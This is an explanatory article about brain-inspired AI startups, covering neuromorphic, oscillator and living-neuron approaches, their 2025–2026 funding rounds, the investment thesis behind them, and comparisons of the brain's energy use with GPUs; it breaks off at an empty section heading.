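# Brain-inspired AI startups and the investment thesis behind them

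## What is a brain-inspired AI company?

A brain-inspired AI company builds a design principle from nervous systems into a chip, a model or a learning rule, without trying to copy a brain. It is usually hoping to make AI that needs far less energy or data than today's. Some of these companies design chips whose circuits behave a little like neurons, others write software for ordinary chips, and at least one computes with living neurons in a dish. Since late 2025, investors have put hundreds of millions of dollars into single companies of this kind, some of which had nothing to sell yet.

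All of them hope to improve on a fairly standard way of building AI.

### How conventional training works

An artificial neural network consists of layers of units that do simple arithmetic. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. The weights, or parameters, store what the network has learned, and training means finding good values for them. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, has billions of parameters or more.

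The smallest possible case has one weight *w*, which turns an input *x* into an output *wx*. If *x* is 2, the right answer is 3 and *w* starts at 0.5, the output is 1, which is 2 too low. The error is commonly measured as the square of this difference, which is 4. Calculus gives the slope of the error with respect to the weight, 2(*wx* − 3)*x*. Here the slope is −8, so a small increase in *w* will lower the error. Gradient descent moves the weight a short step against the slope. With a step size of 0.05, *w* rises to 0.9, the output rises to 1.8 and the error falls to 1.44. After enough repetitions, *w* settles near 1.5, the value that gives the right answer.

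In a deep network, most weights sit many layers away from the output, and it is not obvious how much each one contributed to the error. Backpropagation works this out. Suppose a second weight *v* multiplies the first one's result, so that the output is *vwx*. The slope for *w* now has *v* as a factor, because *w* affects the output only through *v*. Backpropagation starts at the output and goes back layer by layer, multiplying in such factors, and finds the slope for every weight in one sweep. The hardware must keep the intermediate results of the forward pass in memory until the sweep reaches them, and the sweep must use the same weights as the forward pass. Many neuroscientists doubt that brains do anything like this, which is one reason some companies look for other learning rules.

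Nearly all large language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. In a transformer, each token (a word or part of a word) draws on the tokens before it, and the network computes how much to draw on each one as it processes the text. The models are trained to predict the next token. Most of the arithmetic is multiplying large matrices, which suits graphics processing units (GPUs), chips with hundreds to thousands of simple cores working in parallel. *The physics of novel computation* (Perkowitz) puts the largest training runs at up to 100,000 GPUs and tens to hundreds of megawatts. *Investing in Unconventional* (Bornstein, Appenzeller and Raghuram, 2025), an essay from the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, mentions hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

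Inference means running a trained model to get outputs, with its weights fixed. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026) contrasts animals, which learn on time scales from seconds to years, with language models, which go through a long, expensive pretraining and then learn nothing during fast inference. Inference needs less power than training but continues for as long as the model is used, and Perkowitz expects it to dominate AI's energy use in the long run. So a company that saves energy only at inference may still be addressing the larger share of that use.

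### Watts, joules and the cost of moving data

A joule is a unit of energy. A watt is one joule per second, and a watt-hour is the energy used at that rate in an hour, or 3,600 joules. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU, draws 700 watts, so it uses 700 watt-hours, or about 2.5 million joules, in an hour. *How can AI be more energy-efficient* (Dinki, 2025) cites an estimate of over 6,000 joules for a single text response from an AI model. This is a little under 2 watt-hours, or what an H100 uses in about nine seconds. Live Science's *Startup's 'oscillator-based' AI technology could be 1,000 times more energy efficient* includes an estimate that training GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, took 1,287 megawatt-hours, as much energy as about 770 million such responses. The two estimates concern different systems, so the comparison gives only a sense of scale.

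Energy efficiency is useful work per joule, so a figure for it needs to specify what counts as work. Chip designers often count arithmetic operations, and *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) puts the H100 at 5.65 trillion operations per joule. But customers want text, images or finished tasks, and a chip that uses little energy per operation can still use a lot per answer if it needs more operations for each one, or if most of its energy goes to something other than arithmetic.

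That something is mostly the movement of data. A conventional computer keeps its memory and processor apart, by millimetres to centimetres on the layouts that Katti and colleagues describe, and every weight has to travel to the processor before it can be used in a multiplication. Moving data means charging and discharging wires, and longer wires take more energy. Engineers call this the von Neumann bottleneck, after the mathematician whose 1945 proposal set the pattern, and Perkowitz writes that moving the data uses more energy than processing it. The problem is worse for large models. Katti and colleagues put OpenAI's GPT-4 at over a trillion parameters, which fill several terabytes, while an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. An operator must therefore spread such a model over dozens of GPUs, and the weights in use have to move from memory to processor again for each new token. (Serving many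 users on the same pass lets them share each transfer but does not eliminate it.) Much of the case for brain-inspired hardware starts from the fact that a synapse, the connection between two neurons in a brain, both stores its strength and applies it in the same place.

### What the companies take from the brain

Companies that build hardware borrow three different things from the brain. Spiking chips borrow its sparse signalling. They run spiking neural networks, whose units stay silent until their input passes a threshold and then send a brief pulse, so the idle parts of a network should use little energy. SpiNNcloud Systems sells one such chip, the SpiNNaker2 processor. Analogue and oscillator chips compute with continuous physical quantities, such as a voltage or the phase of an oscillation, instead of binary digits. Unconventional AI is developing chips like these, and its *Un-0* describes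 the company's first model, which generates images with coupled oscillators. The oscillators start at random phases and pull one another into a pattern, which a decoder turns into an image. Other companies use living neurons as the hardware. The Biological Computing Co., the subject of Fortune's *Two neurosurgeons raised $25 million betting brain cells can someday outcompute silicon* (2026), grew out of an experiment in which its founders fed real-world data to a dish of neurons and analysed the output.

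The rest work mainly on software. Some change the learning rule or the design of the model. For example, Sapient Intelligence, a Singapore company, couples a slow module to a fast one in its Hierarchical Reasoning Model, by analogy with the brain's different time scales. Others want AI that learns from little data, such as Flapping Airplanes, which estimates that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than current models, according to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*. Still others, including Flourish, study real brains to find principles that nobody has yet described. Flourish wants models that need significantly less power than large language models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026).

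A company can belong to more than one class. Flapping Airplanes may give up gradient descent, which would also make it a learning-rule company, and Bornstein and colleagues list both spiking neurons and oscillators as possible directions for Unconventional AI. It helps to ask whether each company promises to save energy or data, since saving one does not necessarily save the other.

### Where the boundary runs

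Ordinary neural networks were also inspired by biology. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts modeled the neuron as a simple on-off unit in 1943, and the designers of early image-recognition networks borrowed from studies of the cat visual cortex. In UC San Diego's *The future of computing is physics*, the physicist Ivan Schuller acknowledges that conventional computing already works like the brain to some extent.

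The usual technical term, "neuromorphic", is also too loose to settle the matter. A neuromorphic chip has circuits that imitate features of neurons, such as sparse signalling and memory placed beside computation. Carver Mead, an engineer at Caltech, coined the term in the 1980s for analogue circuits, but people now also apply it to digital chips and even software. *Neuromorphic algorithms for brain implants* traces this change. By 2022, industry used the term so loosely that its broadest sense covered many, if not all, of the AI chips in *AI and ML Accelerator Survey and Trends*.

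Plenty of energy-efficient hardware is not modeled on neurons. Groq and Cerebras, two American chip companies, address the von Neumann bottleneck by putting a lot of memory on the processor itself. Thermodynamic computing, which uses random heat fluctuations in a circuit to compute, comes from physics. In lecture slides on neuromorphic hardware, Mizrahi (2024) distinguishes such physics-inspired machines from neuroscience-inspired ones. Engineers design the physics-inspired machines so that the system's lowest-energy state is the answer, while the neuroscience-inspired ones have units that spike or oscillate and often learn by local rules.

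A workable test is whether the company names a principle from nervous systems, and whether its product would be different without that principle. A transformer on a GPU fails, since hardly anyone now justifies the design by comparing it to neurons. IBM's NorthPole chip passes narrowly. It dropped the spikes that its 2014 predecessor imitated, but it keeps memory next to computation. Unconventional AI is arguable. Its oscillators follow the Kuramoto model, which describes synchronisation in general, but the venture firm Lightspeed, in *Investing In Unconventional AI* (2025), presents the plan as silicon circuits with dynamics like those of biological neurons, so it counts. Flapping Airplanes is the hardest to place. In *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes*, written to explain why the venture firm Sequoia invested, Cahn calls the name a nod to a more biological notion of intelligence and expects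 bets in a variety of directions. So far, then, the company has taken a target from the brain but no particular mechanism. It belongs here because its backers argue from biology, though a neuroscientist might recognise nothing in what it eventually builds.

### The investment thesis

The argument for funding such companies is older than the present crop. Sam Altman, an early backer of the chip startup Rain, told Reuters in an email, which NDTV carried, that Rain's "neuromorphic approach could vastly reduce the costs of creating powerful AI models". Spelled out, the thesis has five premises:

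1. The brain shows that much greater efficiency is possible.
2. Engineers can find the principle responsible and build it.
3. The result will match conventional AI in quality.
4. The advantage will last until products ship.
5. Customers will pay enough for it.

Investors state the first premise most confidently. Lightspeed compares the brain's 20 watts with the kilowatt or more that a new GPU uses, and calls the gap one of the largest opportunities in technology. Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026) also hold, in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, that brains learn and reason on orders of magnitude less energy than AI does. But the brain shows only that living cells can do this. The second premise is that silicon can too, and investors have less evidence for it. Bornstein and colleagues name oscillators, thermodynamics and spiking neurons as promising directions for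 Unconventional AI. These are fairly different ideas, which suggests that the company does not yet know which principle would make its hardware efficient.

Press and company accounts of a model's quality can differ. The Next Web's *Unconventional AI releases its first model, built on an oscillator architecture* describes Un-0's pictures as on par with those of state-of-the-art image generators. In its own post, quoted by Live Science, the company compares Un-0 to the leading methods as they were when they first appeared, and acknowledges that conventional generators are still stronger.

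The fourth premise concerns how quickly ordinary chips improve. Katti and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the energy efficiency of computing doubled about every 1.57 years. At that pace, ordinary chips would become about nine times as efficient in five years, and a startup's thousandfold lead over today's chips would shrink to about 110-fold if its product took that long to arrive. They think the trend is flattening, which would help the startups. Bornstein and colleagues still seem aware of the danger, since they argue that only a step change in performance can win a place beside Nvidia's hardware and software.

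Lightspeed points to projections that energy supply will constrain computing within three to four years. If so, customers with a fixed supply of electricity should pay well for more output per watt. *In-Sensor-Memory Computing for Post-Von Neumann Intelligence* cites a forecast by the research firm Yole Group that the market for neuromorphic sensing and computing will grow from only $28 million in 2024 to more than $8.3 billion by 2034.

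Companies that promise data efficiency need the same chain, with data in place of joules. Cahn argues that AI developers have run out of internet text and are now limited by data rather than computing power. GV's *Better Wings* adds that models train on more data than a person perceives in a lifetime but still lack human fluidity and robustness.

The thesis fails if any one of the five premises is false. If each had a 70% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones were, all five would be true about 17% of the time. That number is only an illustration, and it does not make the investment foolish, because a venture fund can accept a low chance of success if the potential return is large enough. Cahn says that a research-first approach should make many bets with a low probability of working. The later sections test the premises by examining, in order, the money already spent, the brain's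 real advantage, each of the technologies, and what customers would pay.

### Four grades of claim

Companies, investors and journalists often quote measured and simulated claims together, though they are very different kinds of evidence. A measured claim is based on results recorded from a physical device. IBM's researchers reported one in 2025, when 288 linked NorthPole chips ran language models at what Perkowitz calls favourable speeds and power usage. A simulated claim comes from a program on an ordinary computer that imitates the proposed system. Un-0 is a simulation. When it came out in June 2026, The Next Web noted that the company had not built a physical chip. Un-0 does produce pictures, but they are not evidence of how much power an oscillator chip would use.

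A projected claim is calculated from assumptions about hardware that does not yet exist at the necessary scale, or at all. One example is the ten-billionfold energy saving in Tom's Hardware's *'Thermodynamic computing' could slash energy use of AI image generation*, whose proponents admit that someone still has to work out how to build the machine. A goal is a number that a company hopes to reach.

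The same figure can appear under two grades. Bornstein and colleagues write that analogue chips could "theoretically" run on about a thousandth of the power of digital ones, but give no calculation. Unconventional AI's own slides, in Krishnamoorthy's *The next substrate for intelligence*, say "Goal: 1000x efficiency in 5 years". The figure should be graded as a goal, which it still was in October 2026, when The Algemeiner's *Unconventional AI Buys Israeli Chip Startup NeuReality to Speed Product Development* (2026) reported the company's latest acquisition.

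Even a measurement can mislead if the two systems did different tasks. In a matched comparison, both systems do the same task to the same quality, and the count includes all the energy, data and computation each one uses. Few published figures meet that standard. One reason is that most neuromorphic processors run networks that engineers first trained on GPUs or other conventional hardware, as Katti and colleagues note, so measurements taken at the chip leave out the resources used in training.

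## Who has funded these companies, and what became of earlier ones?

Most recent funding has gone to companies that had no product when they raised it. Among them, Unconventional AI, Flourish and Flapping Airplanes together raised about $2.2 billion between December 2025 and October 2026. Companies that already sell brain-inspired chips raised far less.

A startup usually raises money in stages, by selling new shares. The first large stage is the seed round and the next is the Series A. The company's valuation is the share price in the latest round multiplied by the total number of shares. Unconventional AI's valuation of $4.5 billion, for example, came from investors paying $475 million for about a tenth of the company, not from an offer to buy all of it.

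| Date | Company | Sum | Valuation | Lead or main investors | Product at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | SpiNNcloud | €10 million, partly grant | Not given | European Innovation Council | Chips and systems in use |
| December 2025 | Unconventional AI | $475 million | $4.5 billion | Andreessen Horowitz, Lightspeed | None |
| December 2025 | BrainChip | $25 million | Not given | Not given | Chips and licences on sale |
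| January 2026 | Flapping Airplanes | $180 million | $1.5 billion | GV, Sequoia, Index | None |
| February 2026 | The Biological Computing Co. | $25 million | Not given | Primary | Early software uses |
| 2026 | Stanhope AI | $8 million | Not given | Frontline Ventures | Trials in drones and robots |
| June 2026 | Flourish | $500 million | $2.5 billion | Lux, GV, Jeff Bezos | None |
| October 2026 | Flapping Airplanes | $1 billion | $6 billion (reported) | Index, Lux | None |
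| November 2026 | Sparxity (formerly SpiNNcloud) | Undisclosed; $90 million raised in total | Not given | ICM HPQC Fund | Systems with more than 30 customers |

The three laboratories took more than nine-tenths of this money, even if one counts everything that Sparxity has raised since 2021.

### Large rounds for laboratories without products

Unconventional AI's thousandfold goal is the boldest of the three. Its chief executive, Naveen Rao, called the $475 million seed round the first phase of a plan that could reach $1 billion, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Unconventional AI Raises $475 Million Seed Round at $4.5 Billion Valuation*. A second phase had apparently not arrived by mid-October 2026, when EconoTimes' *Etched, Unconventional AI and Legora Disclose $2.075 Billion in Funding* (2026) listed only the seed round. About a week later, the company announced that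 it was buying NeuReality, an Israeli chip startup, for an undisclosed amount of cash and stock, according to The Algemeiner. Rao expects to spend several years testing prototypes and says he is deliberately not chasing early revenue. The nearest thing to a product so far is Un-0, a simulated image generator. Deutscher's *Unconventional AI debuts oscillator-based Un-0 model series* (2026) covered its release in June.

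Flourish is aiming lower. According to SiliconANGLE, it estimates that a server GPU uses about 30 times as much energy as the brain to process information, and it hopes to cut the GPU's power draw by more than a factor of ten. The company was already discussing a $2.5 billion valuation at the end of April, when Bloomberg's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) named Lux Capital and GV, Alphabet's venture arm, as major investors. Amazon founder Jeff Bezos reportedly supplied about a fifth of the round, which would be $100 million. Flourish plans to equip a neuroscience laboratory with electron microscopes, which can cost millions of dollars each, and reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years. Before then, it wants to offer a model that learns continuously on consumer devices, and it is reportedly talking to a chipmaker about a processor to run it.

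Flapping Airplanes has raised the most. Its seed round brought in $180 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion, according to a Harvard Department of Statistics notice about one of the founders, *Asher Spector Featured in the Wall Street Journal* (2026). In October 2026 the company announced another $1 billion in funding. Bloomberg reported a valuation of $6 billion, which the company did not announce, according to EconoTimes' *Flapping Airplanes Raises $1 Billion; Bloomberg Reports $6 Billion Valuation* (2026).

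The valuation had quadrupled in nine months, but the seed investors' shares have probably gained less than that. If both valuations include the new money, the company was worth $5 billion just before the October round, compared with $1.5 billion just after the January one. Each old share would then be worth about 3.3 times as much. The rest of the increase is the $1 billion that the new investors put in.

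It isn't obvious what the company did to earn even that. It still had no product and, according to Rojas (2026) in *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff*, no revenue. Its pitch has widened. Asher Spector now argues that demand for AI will outrun the supply of chips as well as data, and that getting 10% more performance from each chip would be enormously valuable, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*. The company has been writing its own version of the software that runs Nvidia's GPUs, and Nvidia is one of its investors. Better GPU software could be a good business, but it doesn't draw on biology, and it looks closer to being sold than anything the company has described on learning from less data.

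### Smaller rounds for companies with customers

SpiNNcloud's €10 million came from the European Innovation Council, an EU body that funds new technology. EBRAINS's *Brain-Tech in action* (2025) describes it as blended funding, part grant and part equity. The company renamed itself Sparxity in October 2026 and closed its Series A in November. It did not disclose the size of the round, according to Stanciuc's *Dresden AI chipmaker Sparxity closes Series A, taking funding to $90M* (2026). A fund for computing and quantum infrastructure led the round, and the chipmaker GlobalFoundries and the venture capital arm of the weapons maker Lockheed Martin also took part.

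Sparxity has much more to show than the three laboratories. It has made more than 70,000 chips across three designs and installed 12 racks of its systems. In 2025, one machine at the Dresden university the company grew out of had 35,000 of its SpiNNaker2 chips. In October 2026, the company set up a multimillion-dollar machine at Germany's Jülich Supercomputing Centre. In November, it signed a letter of intent, which is weaker than an order, with T-Systems, Deutsche Telekom's business arm. Sparxity also says its revenue quadrupled between 2024 and 2025, but that growth is hard to judge without the starting figure.

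Sparxity changed its pitch along with its name. It now talks about "dynamic sparsity", which means skipping the parts of a model that a given task does not need. The change is fairly small, since sparse signalling is what spiking chips took from the brain. But the company apparently thinks data centres would rather buy sparse computing than brain-inspired computing.

BrainChip, whose Akida design runs AI on milliwatts of power, sells to makers of wearables, sensors and other small devices. It licenses the design to companies that want to build their own chips and sells a finished chip, the AKD1500, to others. SiliconANGLE's *BrainChip lands $25M to bring neuromorphic AI to the edge* (2025) names two companies that are adopting the technology: HaiLa Technologies, for wearables that classify images, and Deep Perception, for drones and mobile devices. Discussing the many kinds of model that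 customers want to run, BrainChip's chief executive, Sean Hehir, said that most people "really don't care" as long as the technology performs well and is easy to use. BrainChip therefore does not expect customers to buy its technology because it resembles the brain.

The other two small rounds went to companies at an earlier stage. The Biological Computing Co. turns recordings of its neurons' activity into software, with early uses such as improving images. Its founders told Garfinkle (2026), in *Two neurosurgeons just raised $25 million*, that they hope to have neurons working inside computing systems in five to ten years. Stanhope AI, a London company, builds on the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that brains act to reduce their uncertainty about the world. It is testing its software in drones and robots with international partners, according to Paladin Capital Group, which took part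 in the round.

### Why is the gap so large?

One might conclude that investors have lost interest in low-power chips that already exist. The rest of the chip market suggests otherwise. In August and September 2026, three startups that do not pitch themselves as brain-inspired each raised roughly $100 million or more:

- Velaura AI raised $110 million at a valuation of over $1 billion. It says its silicon cuts AI's power use by a factor of two to four, and it is talking to three of the four largest cloud companies, according to Dina (2026), in *Velaura AI raises $110mn for low-power AI chips*.
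- SiMa.ai raised $150 million at $1.45 billion for chips that run AI on robots, drones and cars. The money will pay for new hardware due in 2028, as Dina (2026), in *SiMa.ai raises $150m at $1.45bn valuation to rival Nvidia at the edge*, reported.
- Efficient Computer (2026) announced agreements for more than $97 million at a valuation of $650 million. Its low-power processor is in volume production, and it hopes to reach data-centre performance at less than a tenth of the energy that current systems use.

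Etched, which makes hardware for running trained models, did far better. Its valuation rose from $10.3 billion to $21 billion in less than four weeks in July and August. It had delivered its first rack to the trading firm Jane Street, which then led the funding round at the higher valuation. EconoTimes puts Etched's customer contracts at more than $1 billion.

A chip company with customers can raise a great deal, and the size of its target market probably explains much of the difference in funding between companies. BrainChip's chips save small amounts of power in small devices. Unconventional AI hopes to replace the GPUs in data centres, and Bornstein and colleagues write that new sites of more than a gigawatt are now routine. A small chance of winning part of that market can be worth more than a good chance of succeeding in wearables.

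Investors seem to discount the large promises heavily. Unconventional AI aims for a thousandfold saving within five years, at least 250 times the two- to fourfold saving Velaura claims, yet its $4.5 billion valuation is less than five times Velaura's. The comparison is crude, because the two companies differ in much besides their targets. Still, $4.5 billion would be a very low price to anyone who really expected Unconventional AI to meet its goal.

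Fashion also influences funding. Investors call startups that put research before products "neolabs", and many of them have no connection with the brain. Rojas cites one count of 29 neolabs founded since June 2024, which have raised $23 billion in total. Fewer than 35% of the neolabs studied had anything to sell. Another count in the same article gives more than 40 labs and over $40 billion, so these totals are rough. Safe Superintelligence, which the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever started in 2024, was reportedly valued at $32 billion with no product and no published research. Given such prices, the $6 billion valuation of Flapping Airplanes is weak evidence that neuroscience has won over investors, who may simply be paying the going rate for a well-regarded research team.

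### The same investors, several times over

Lux Capital has backed all three large laboratories. GV and Sequoia both invested in each of Flapping Airplanes' two rounds. GV has also backed Flourish, and Sequoia has also backed Unconventional AI. Lightspeed lists Bezos among Unconventional AI's investors, so he too has a stake in two of the three.

Backing several of these companies makes sense for a fund. If three companies each had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 27%. The true figure would be lower because these companies' chances are not independent. They all depend on the brain's efficiency coming from something that engineers can find and reuse, and if it doesn't, they will probably fail together. Some of the same people also helped set the three valuations, so the valuations are not independent judgments.

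Several investors already knew the founders well. Thomas Reardon, who co-founded Flourish, is a venture partner at Lux, according to Bloomberg. The Next Web's *The man who built Internet Explorer wants to teach AI to think* notes that Lux and GV had also backed his previous company, CTRL-labs. Index Ventures' *Taking Flight* says one of the firm's investors had known Asher Spector since they were students at Harvard. The investor had met Spector's brother Ben through Prod, a student-run startup incubator that Ben co-founded. Etched also came out of Prod.

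An investor who knows a founder this way learns things that no pitch would reveal, but outsiders can infer very little about the technology from the relationship. Rao's stake is perhaps a better signal, since Lightspeed says he put a significant amount of his own money into Unconventional AI.

### What the investors say persuaded them

Five venture firms have published essays on why they invested in Unconventional AI or Flapping Airplanes. All five praise the founders, and two come close to saying the idea was secondary. Cahn, of Sequoia, opens by describing the kind of founder one would back "no matter what they are working on", and says he felt this way when he met the Spector brothers. Index Ventures begins with almost the same thought. Bornstein and colleagues, at Andreessen Horowitz, admit that analogue computers have had trouble scaling before, and say the one thing they know "for sure"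 is that Unconventional AI's team is among the best in the world for the job.

They also make a technical argument. Training a model amounts to fitting a probability distribution, for instance over the next word. A GPU can only represent such a distribution as a long array of numbers, which it processes with exact arithmetic. An analogue circuit might hold the distribution directly in the physical state of its components and so avoid much of the work. The idea is appealing but incomplete, because most of the work of producing a language model's output distribution is ordinary matrix multiplication, which involves no randomness. A chip suited to representing probabilities would still have to do that multiplication efficiently, or run a different kind of model that needs less of it.

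Lightspeed's case is more economic. Besides warning about energy supply, it argues that the usual improvement in chips has effectively ended. It also points out that AI workloads are unusually alike, which suits specialised hardware, and that demand is now large enough to justify very expensive research. These last two points are probably the best commercial arguments in any of the essays, but they apply equally to Etched or to Nvidia's own research budget, so they don't favour brain-inspired designs.

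The backers of Flapping Airplanes mostly base their case for it on how research should be organised. Cahn describes one camp that would spend as much as possible on scaling up today's models and favours projects that pay off in one or two years, and another that thinks two or three breakthroughs are still missing and would support projects lasting five to ten years. He sides with the second. He worries that large AI companies have drawn so many researchers away from PhD programmes that the breakthroughs could be delayed. The laboratory is supposed to offer the independence of a PhD while closing some of the pay gap with big technology companies. Index Ventures likewise doesn't want the founders to be tied to a single technical path at the start.

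The freedom to change methods whenever one fails is reasonable for research, but it makes a company hard to judge as an investment from outside, because no particular failure counts against it. Its backers could wait ten years and still say it was close to finding the right idea. Outsiders can at least check whether a company has met a target with a deadline, such as Unconventional AI's thousandfold saving in five years.

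GV criticizes what it calls a "scale orthodoxy" in the large laboratories and notes that some of the firms that backed those laboratories are also backing Flapping Airplanes. GV takes this as evidence that newcomers can still win big. But a firm with a large stake in conventional AI has good reason to buy a small stake in whatever might replace it, even if it thinks the replacement unlikely, so these investments look as much like a hedge as a sign of conviction.

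Investors in the smaller companies tend to cite what those companies have already done. Matthew Gould of ICM HPQC Fund said that Sparxity had shown it could manufacture its technology and deploy it with major customers. Zoe Chambers of Frontline Ventures praised Stanhope AI for getting from academic papers to a working system. By contrast, none of the five essays on the large laboratories reports a measurement of the energy or data that the company's technology saves, and there was probably nothing to measure in December 2025 and January 2026.

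### What became of earlier companies

When the investors cite past successes, they mostly cite the founders' previous companies. According to The Algemeiner, Rao sold the chip startup Nervana to Intel for more than $400 million and the software company MosaicML to Databricks for $1.3 billion. These are excellent results, but neither company tested whether imitating the brain is profitable. Nervana designed digital chips for conventional neural networks, and MosaicML's software helped customers train such networks.

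Nervana's investors did well from its sale to Intel, even though its chip never became an important product. Intel gave up on Nervana's training chips in 2020, soon after it bought a rival designer, Habana Labs, but the investors had received their money years earlier.

CTRL-labs, Reardon's company, was closer to neuroscience. It built a wristband that picks up the electrical signals of nerves and turns them into computer commands. By August 2019 it had raised more than $67 million, according to Fortune (2019). Reardon said it could observe the motor nervous system at the level of a single neuron without surgery, and Josh Wolfe of Lux imagined people tapping their fingers together to start Spotify. Meta bought the company later that year for between $500 million and $1 billion. The technology now underlies the Meta Neural Band, which lets people control smart glasses with hand gestures.

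CTRL-labs succeeded both as an investment and as a technology, which shows that Reardon can turn difficult neuroscience into a product. But reading signals from nerves is a different problem from building AI on the brain's principles, so success at one is only modest evidence about the other.

BrainChip and Sparxity are more direct tests, because both have put brain-inspired chips on the market. They have shown that such chips can be manufactured and that some customers want them. Public money paid for much of the early work behind Sparxity, since researchers in Dresden developed SpiNNaker2 within the Human Brain Project, a large European research programme. Neither company has yet shown that the market is large. Sparxity's best-documented sale is worth several million dollars, while Etched has contracts for more than $1 billion.

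The lesson from a brain-inspired AI company's failure depends on why it failed. If its chip or model missed its target in a fair test, that is evidence against the idea. If the company ran out of money before the test, nobody learns much about the idea. If the chip worked but too few people bought it, that is evidence about the market, or perhaps about the software that customers would have had to rewrite to use it.

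The size of a funding round affects which of these outcomes is likely. Stanhope AI's $8 million would pay 20 people $200,000 a year for two years, with nothing left for equipment, so the company could run out of money even if its technology works. Flapping Airplanes has raised $1.18 billion, enough to operate for almost 12 years at $100 million a year without customers or results. We would therefore learn almost nothing from its survival until 2030. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of the other two large laboratories.

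Sales can also be hard to interpret. Unconventional AI did not disclose what it paid for NeuReality, so outsiders cannot tell whether NeuReality's investors made a profit or recovered only part of their money.

A success rate worked out from cases like these would be misleading. Investors mention Nervana and CTRL-labs because they sold well, and BrainChip and Sparxity are easy to find because they are still in business, but companies that closed quietly do not appear in anybody's funding announcement. Suppose investors had backed 40 brain-inspired companies over some period, four were sold at a profit, and people remember only those four and one famous collapse. The success rate among the remembered companies would be 80%, but the real rate would be 10%. A list of notorious failures would make the rate look far too low. To get a real rate, someone would have to start with every such company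 funded in certain years, follow them all for the same length of time, and record why each one ended.

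## How much more efficient is the brain than a computer?

A human brain seems to need tens of thousands of times less energy to learn than a leading AI model, but it may no longer have an energy advantage at answering written questions. Founders most often argue that AI could run on about 20 watts because the brain does, which ignores the difference between learning and answering. *The 80-Year Bet* (Rao and Bornstein, 2025) compares those 20 watts with data centres that use 4% of US electricity. Flourish's version of the argument, according to Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish* (2026), is that AI could run on a laptop's worth of power instead of a server rack's.

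The 20-watt figure is approximate. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, for example, uses 12 watts. But the choice of what to compare changes the efficiency estimate by far more than a factor of two.

### One brain against one chip

An H100 uses 700 watts, as much power as 35 brains. Flourish's 30-fold estimate is probably a comparison of this kind. The chip also needs a server, a network and cooling. With the research group Epoch AI's allowances for these, the total is about 1,700 watts, or 85 brains.

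A comparison of efficiency has to account for the work done as well as the power used. In *More than MACs*, Olin-Ammentorp (2025) compares energy use per word. People speak at about 200 words a minute, so a 20-watt brain uses about 6 joules per word. A 700-watt chip would match that if it produced about 117 words a second across all its users. Olin-Ammentorp took public measurements of 12 language models on recent Nvidia chips, assumed two tokens per word, and found that the models used clearly less energy per word than a speaker's brain.

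The models achieved this only because the chips processed many requests at once, which engineers call batching. Olin-Ammentorp's formula for the energy per token is *m* + *k*/*b*, where *b* is the number of requests in the batch, *m* is the energy used for each request's own computation and *k* is the energy used to load the model's weights from memory. The loading energy per token is therefore 100 times lower in a batch of 100 requests than for a lone user.

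The brain gets no such saving, because it serves only one user. It also seems to store far more. Olin-Ammentorp multiplies 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses by about 4.7 bits each and gets 59 to 590 terabytes. Even the lower figure would fill the memory of about 740 H100s, which draw more than 500 kilowatts at full power. Nobody knows whether an AI system would need that much memory to match a person. If it did, the brain's advantage would be largest in something like a robot, which has to respond at once and serves only one user, and smallest in a busy data centre, where Unconventional AI hopes to sell. Riaz, in *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power*, expects neuromorphic chips to work alongside GPUs on the jobs that suit the new chips, rather than replace GPUs.

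### The energy cost of learning

A brain running on 20 watts uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in 20 years. Training GPT-3 reportedly took 1,287 megawatt-hours, as much as 367 brains use in that time. Leading models now take far more. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took 310,000 megawatt-hours, or as much as about 88,000 brains. The estimate is based on 246 million hours of H100 use, which Epoch inferred from xAI's often vague statements. It could be well off, but it would have to be thousands of times too high to change the conclusion that training a leading model takes far more energy than running a brain for 20 years.

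The ratio could reasonably be lower or higher. A brain cannot learn without a body, so Olin-Ammentorp counts the whole body's 100 watts, which would cut the ratio to about 18,000. But the final training run uses only part of the energy needed to develop a model. Ostrovsky (2026) reports in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that the final run accounts for less than a quarter of research and development computing at OpenAI and two Chinese developers. If the same is true of xAI, developing Grok 4 took more energy than 350,000 brains use in 20 years.

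Sam Altman thinks such comparisons are unfair to AI. Futurism quotes him as saying that training a human takes "20 years of life and all of the food you eat", and before that the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived. The 100-watt figure already includes the energy in the food. Evolution is harder to account for, but if most of the training happened during evolution, then childhood is more like fine-tuning a trained model, and 3.5 megawatt-hours is much too low for the energy used in training.

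But evolution cannot have handed down a trained brain. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which take up less than a gigabyte, whereas the synapses hold at least 59 terabytes by Olin-Ammentorp's estimate. We must inherit something more compact, such as a wiring plan and a set of learning rules, and get the rest from growth and experience. This inheritance may also help explain why children learn from so little data. The small size of the genome is encouraging for a startup, because whatever evolution found is short enough to copy. However, nobody can yet read the relevant parts of the genome, and finding the same rules independently might take a very long search.

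A better argument for AI is that a model needs training only once, after which a company can copy its weights, whereas every person has to grow up. If 88,000 people use Grok 4, its training energy comes to 3.5 megawatt-hours each, as much as one brain uses in its first 20 years. With a billion users, roughly the weekly number Ostrovsky gives for ChatGPT, it would be 310 watt-hours each, which a brain uses in less than 16 hours.

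A billion users can share the same training only if they can all use the same model. A robot that has to learn its way around one particular house needs its own training, and so do the continuously learning personal devices that Flourish has in mind. The brain's advantage in learning is therefore a much better argument for products like these than for another general chatbot.

### The energy cost of an answer

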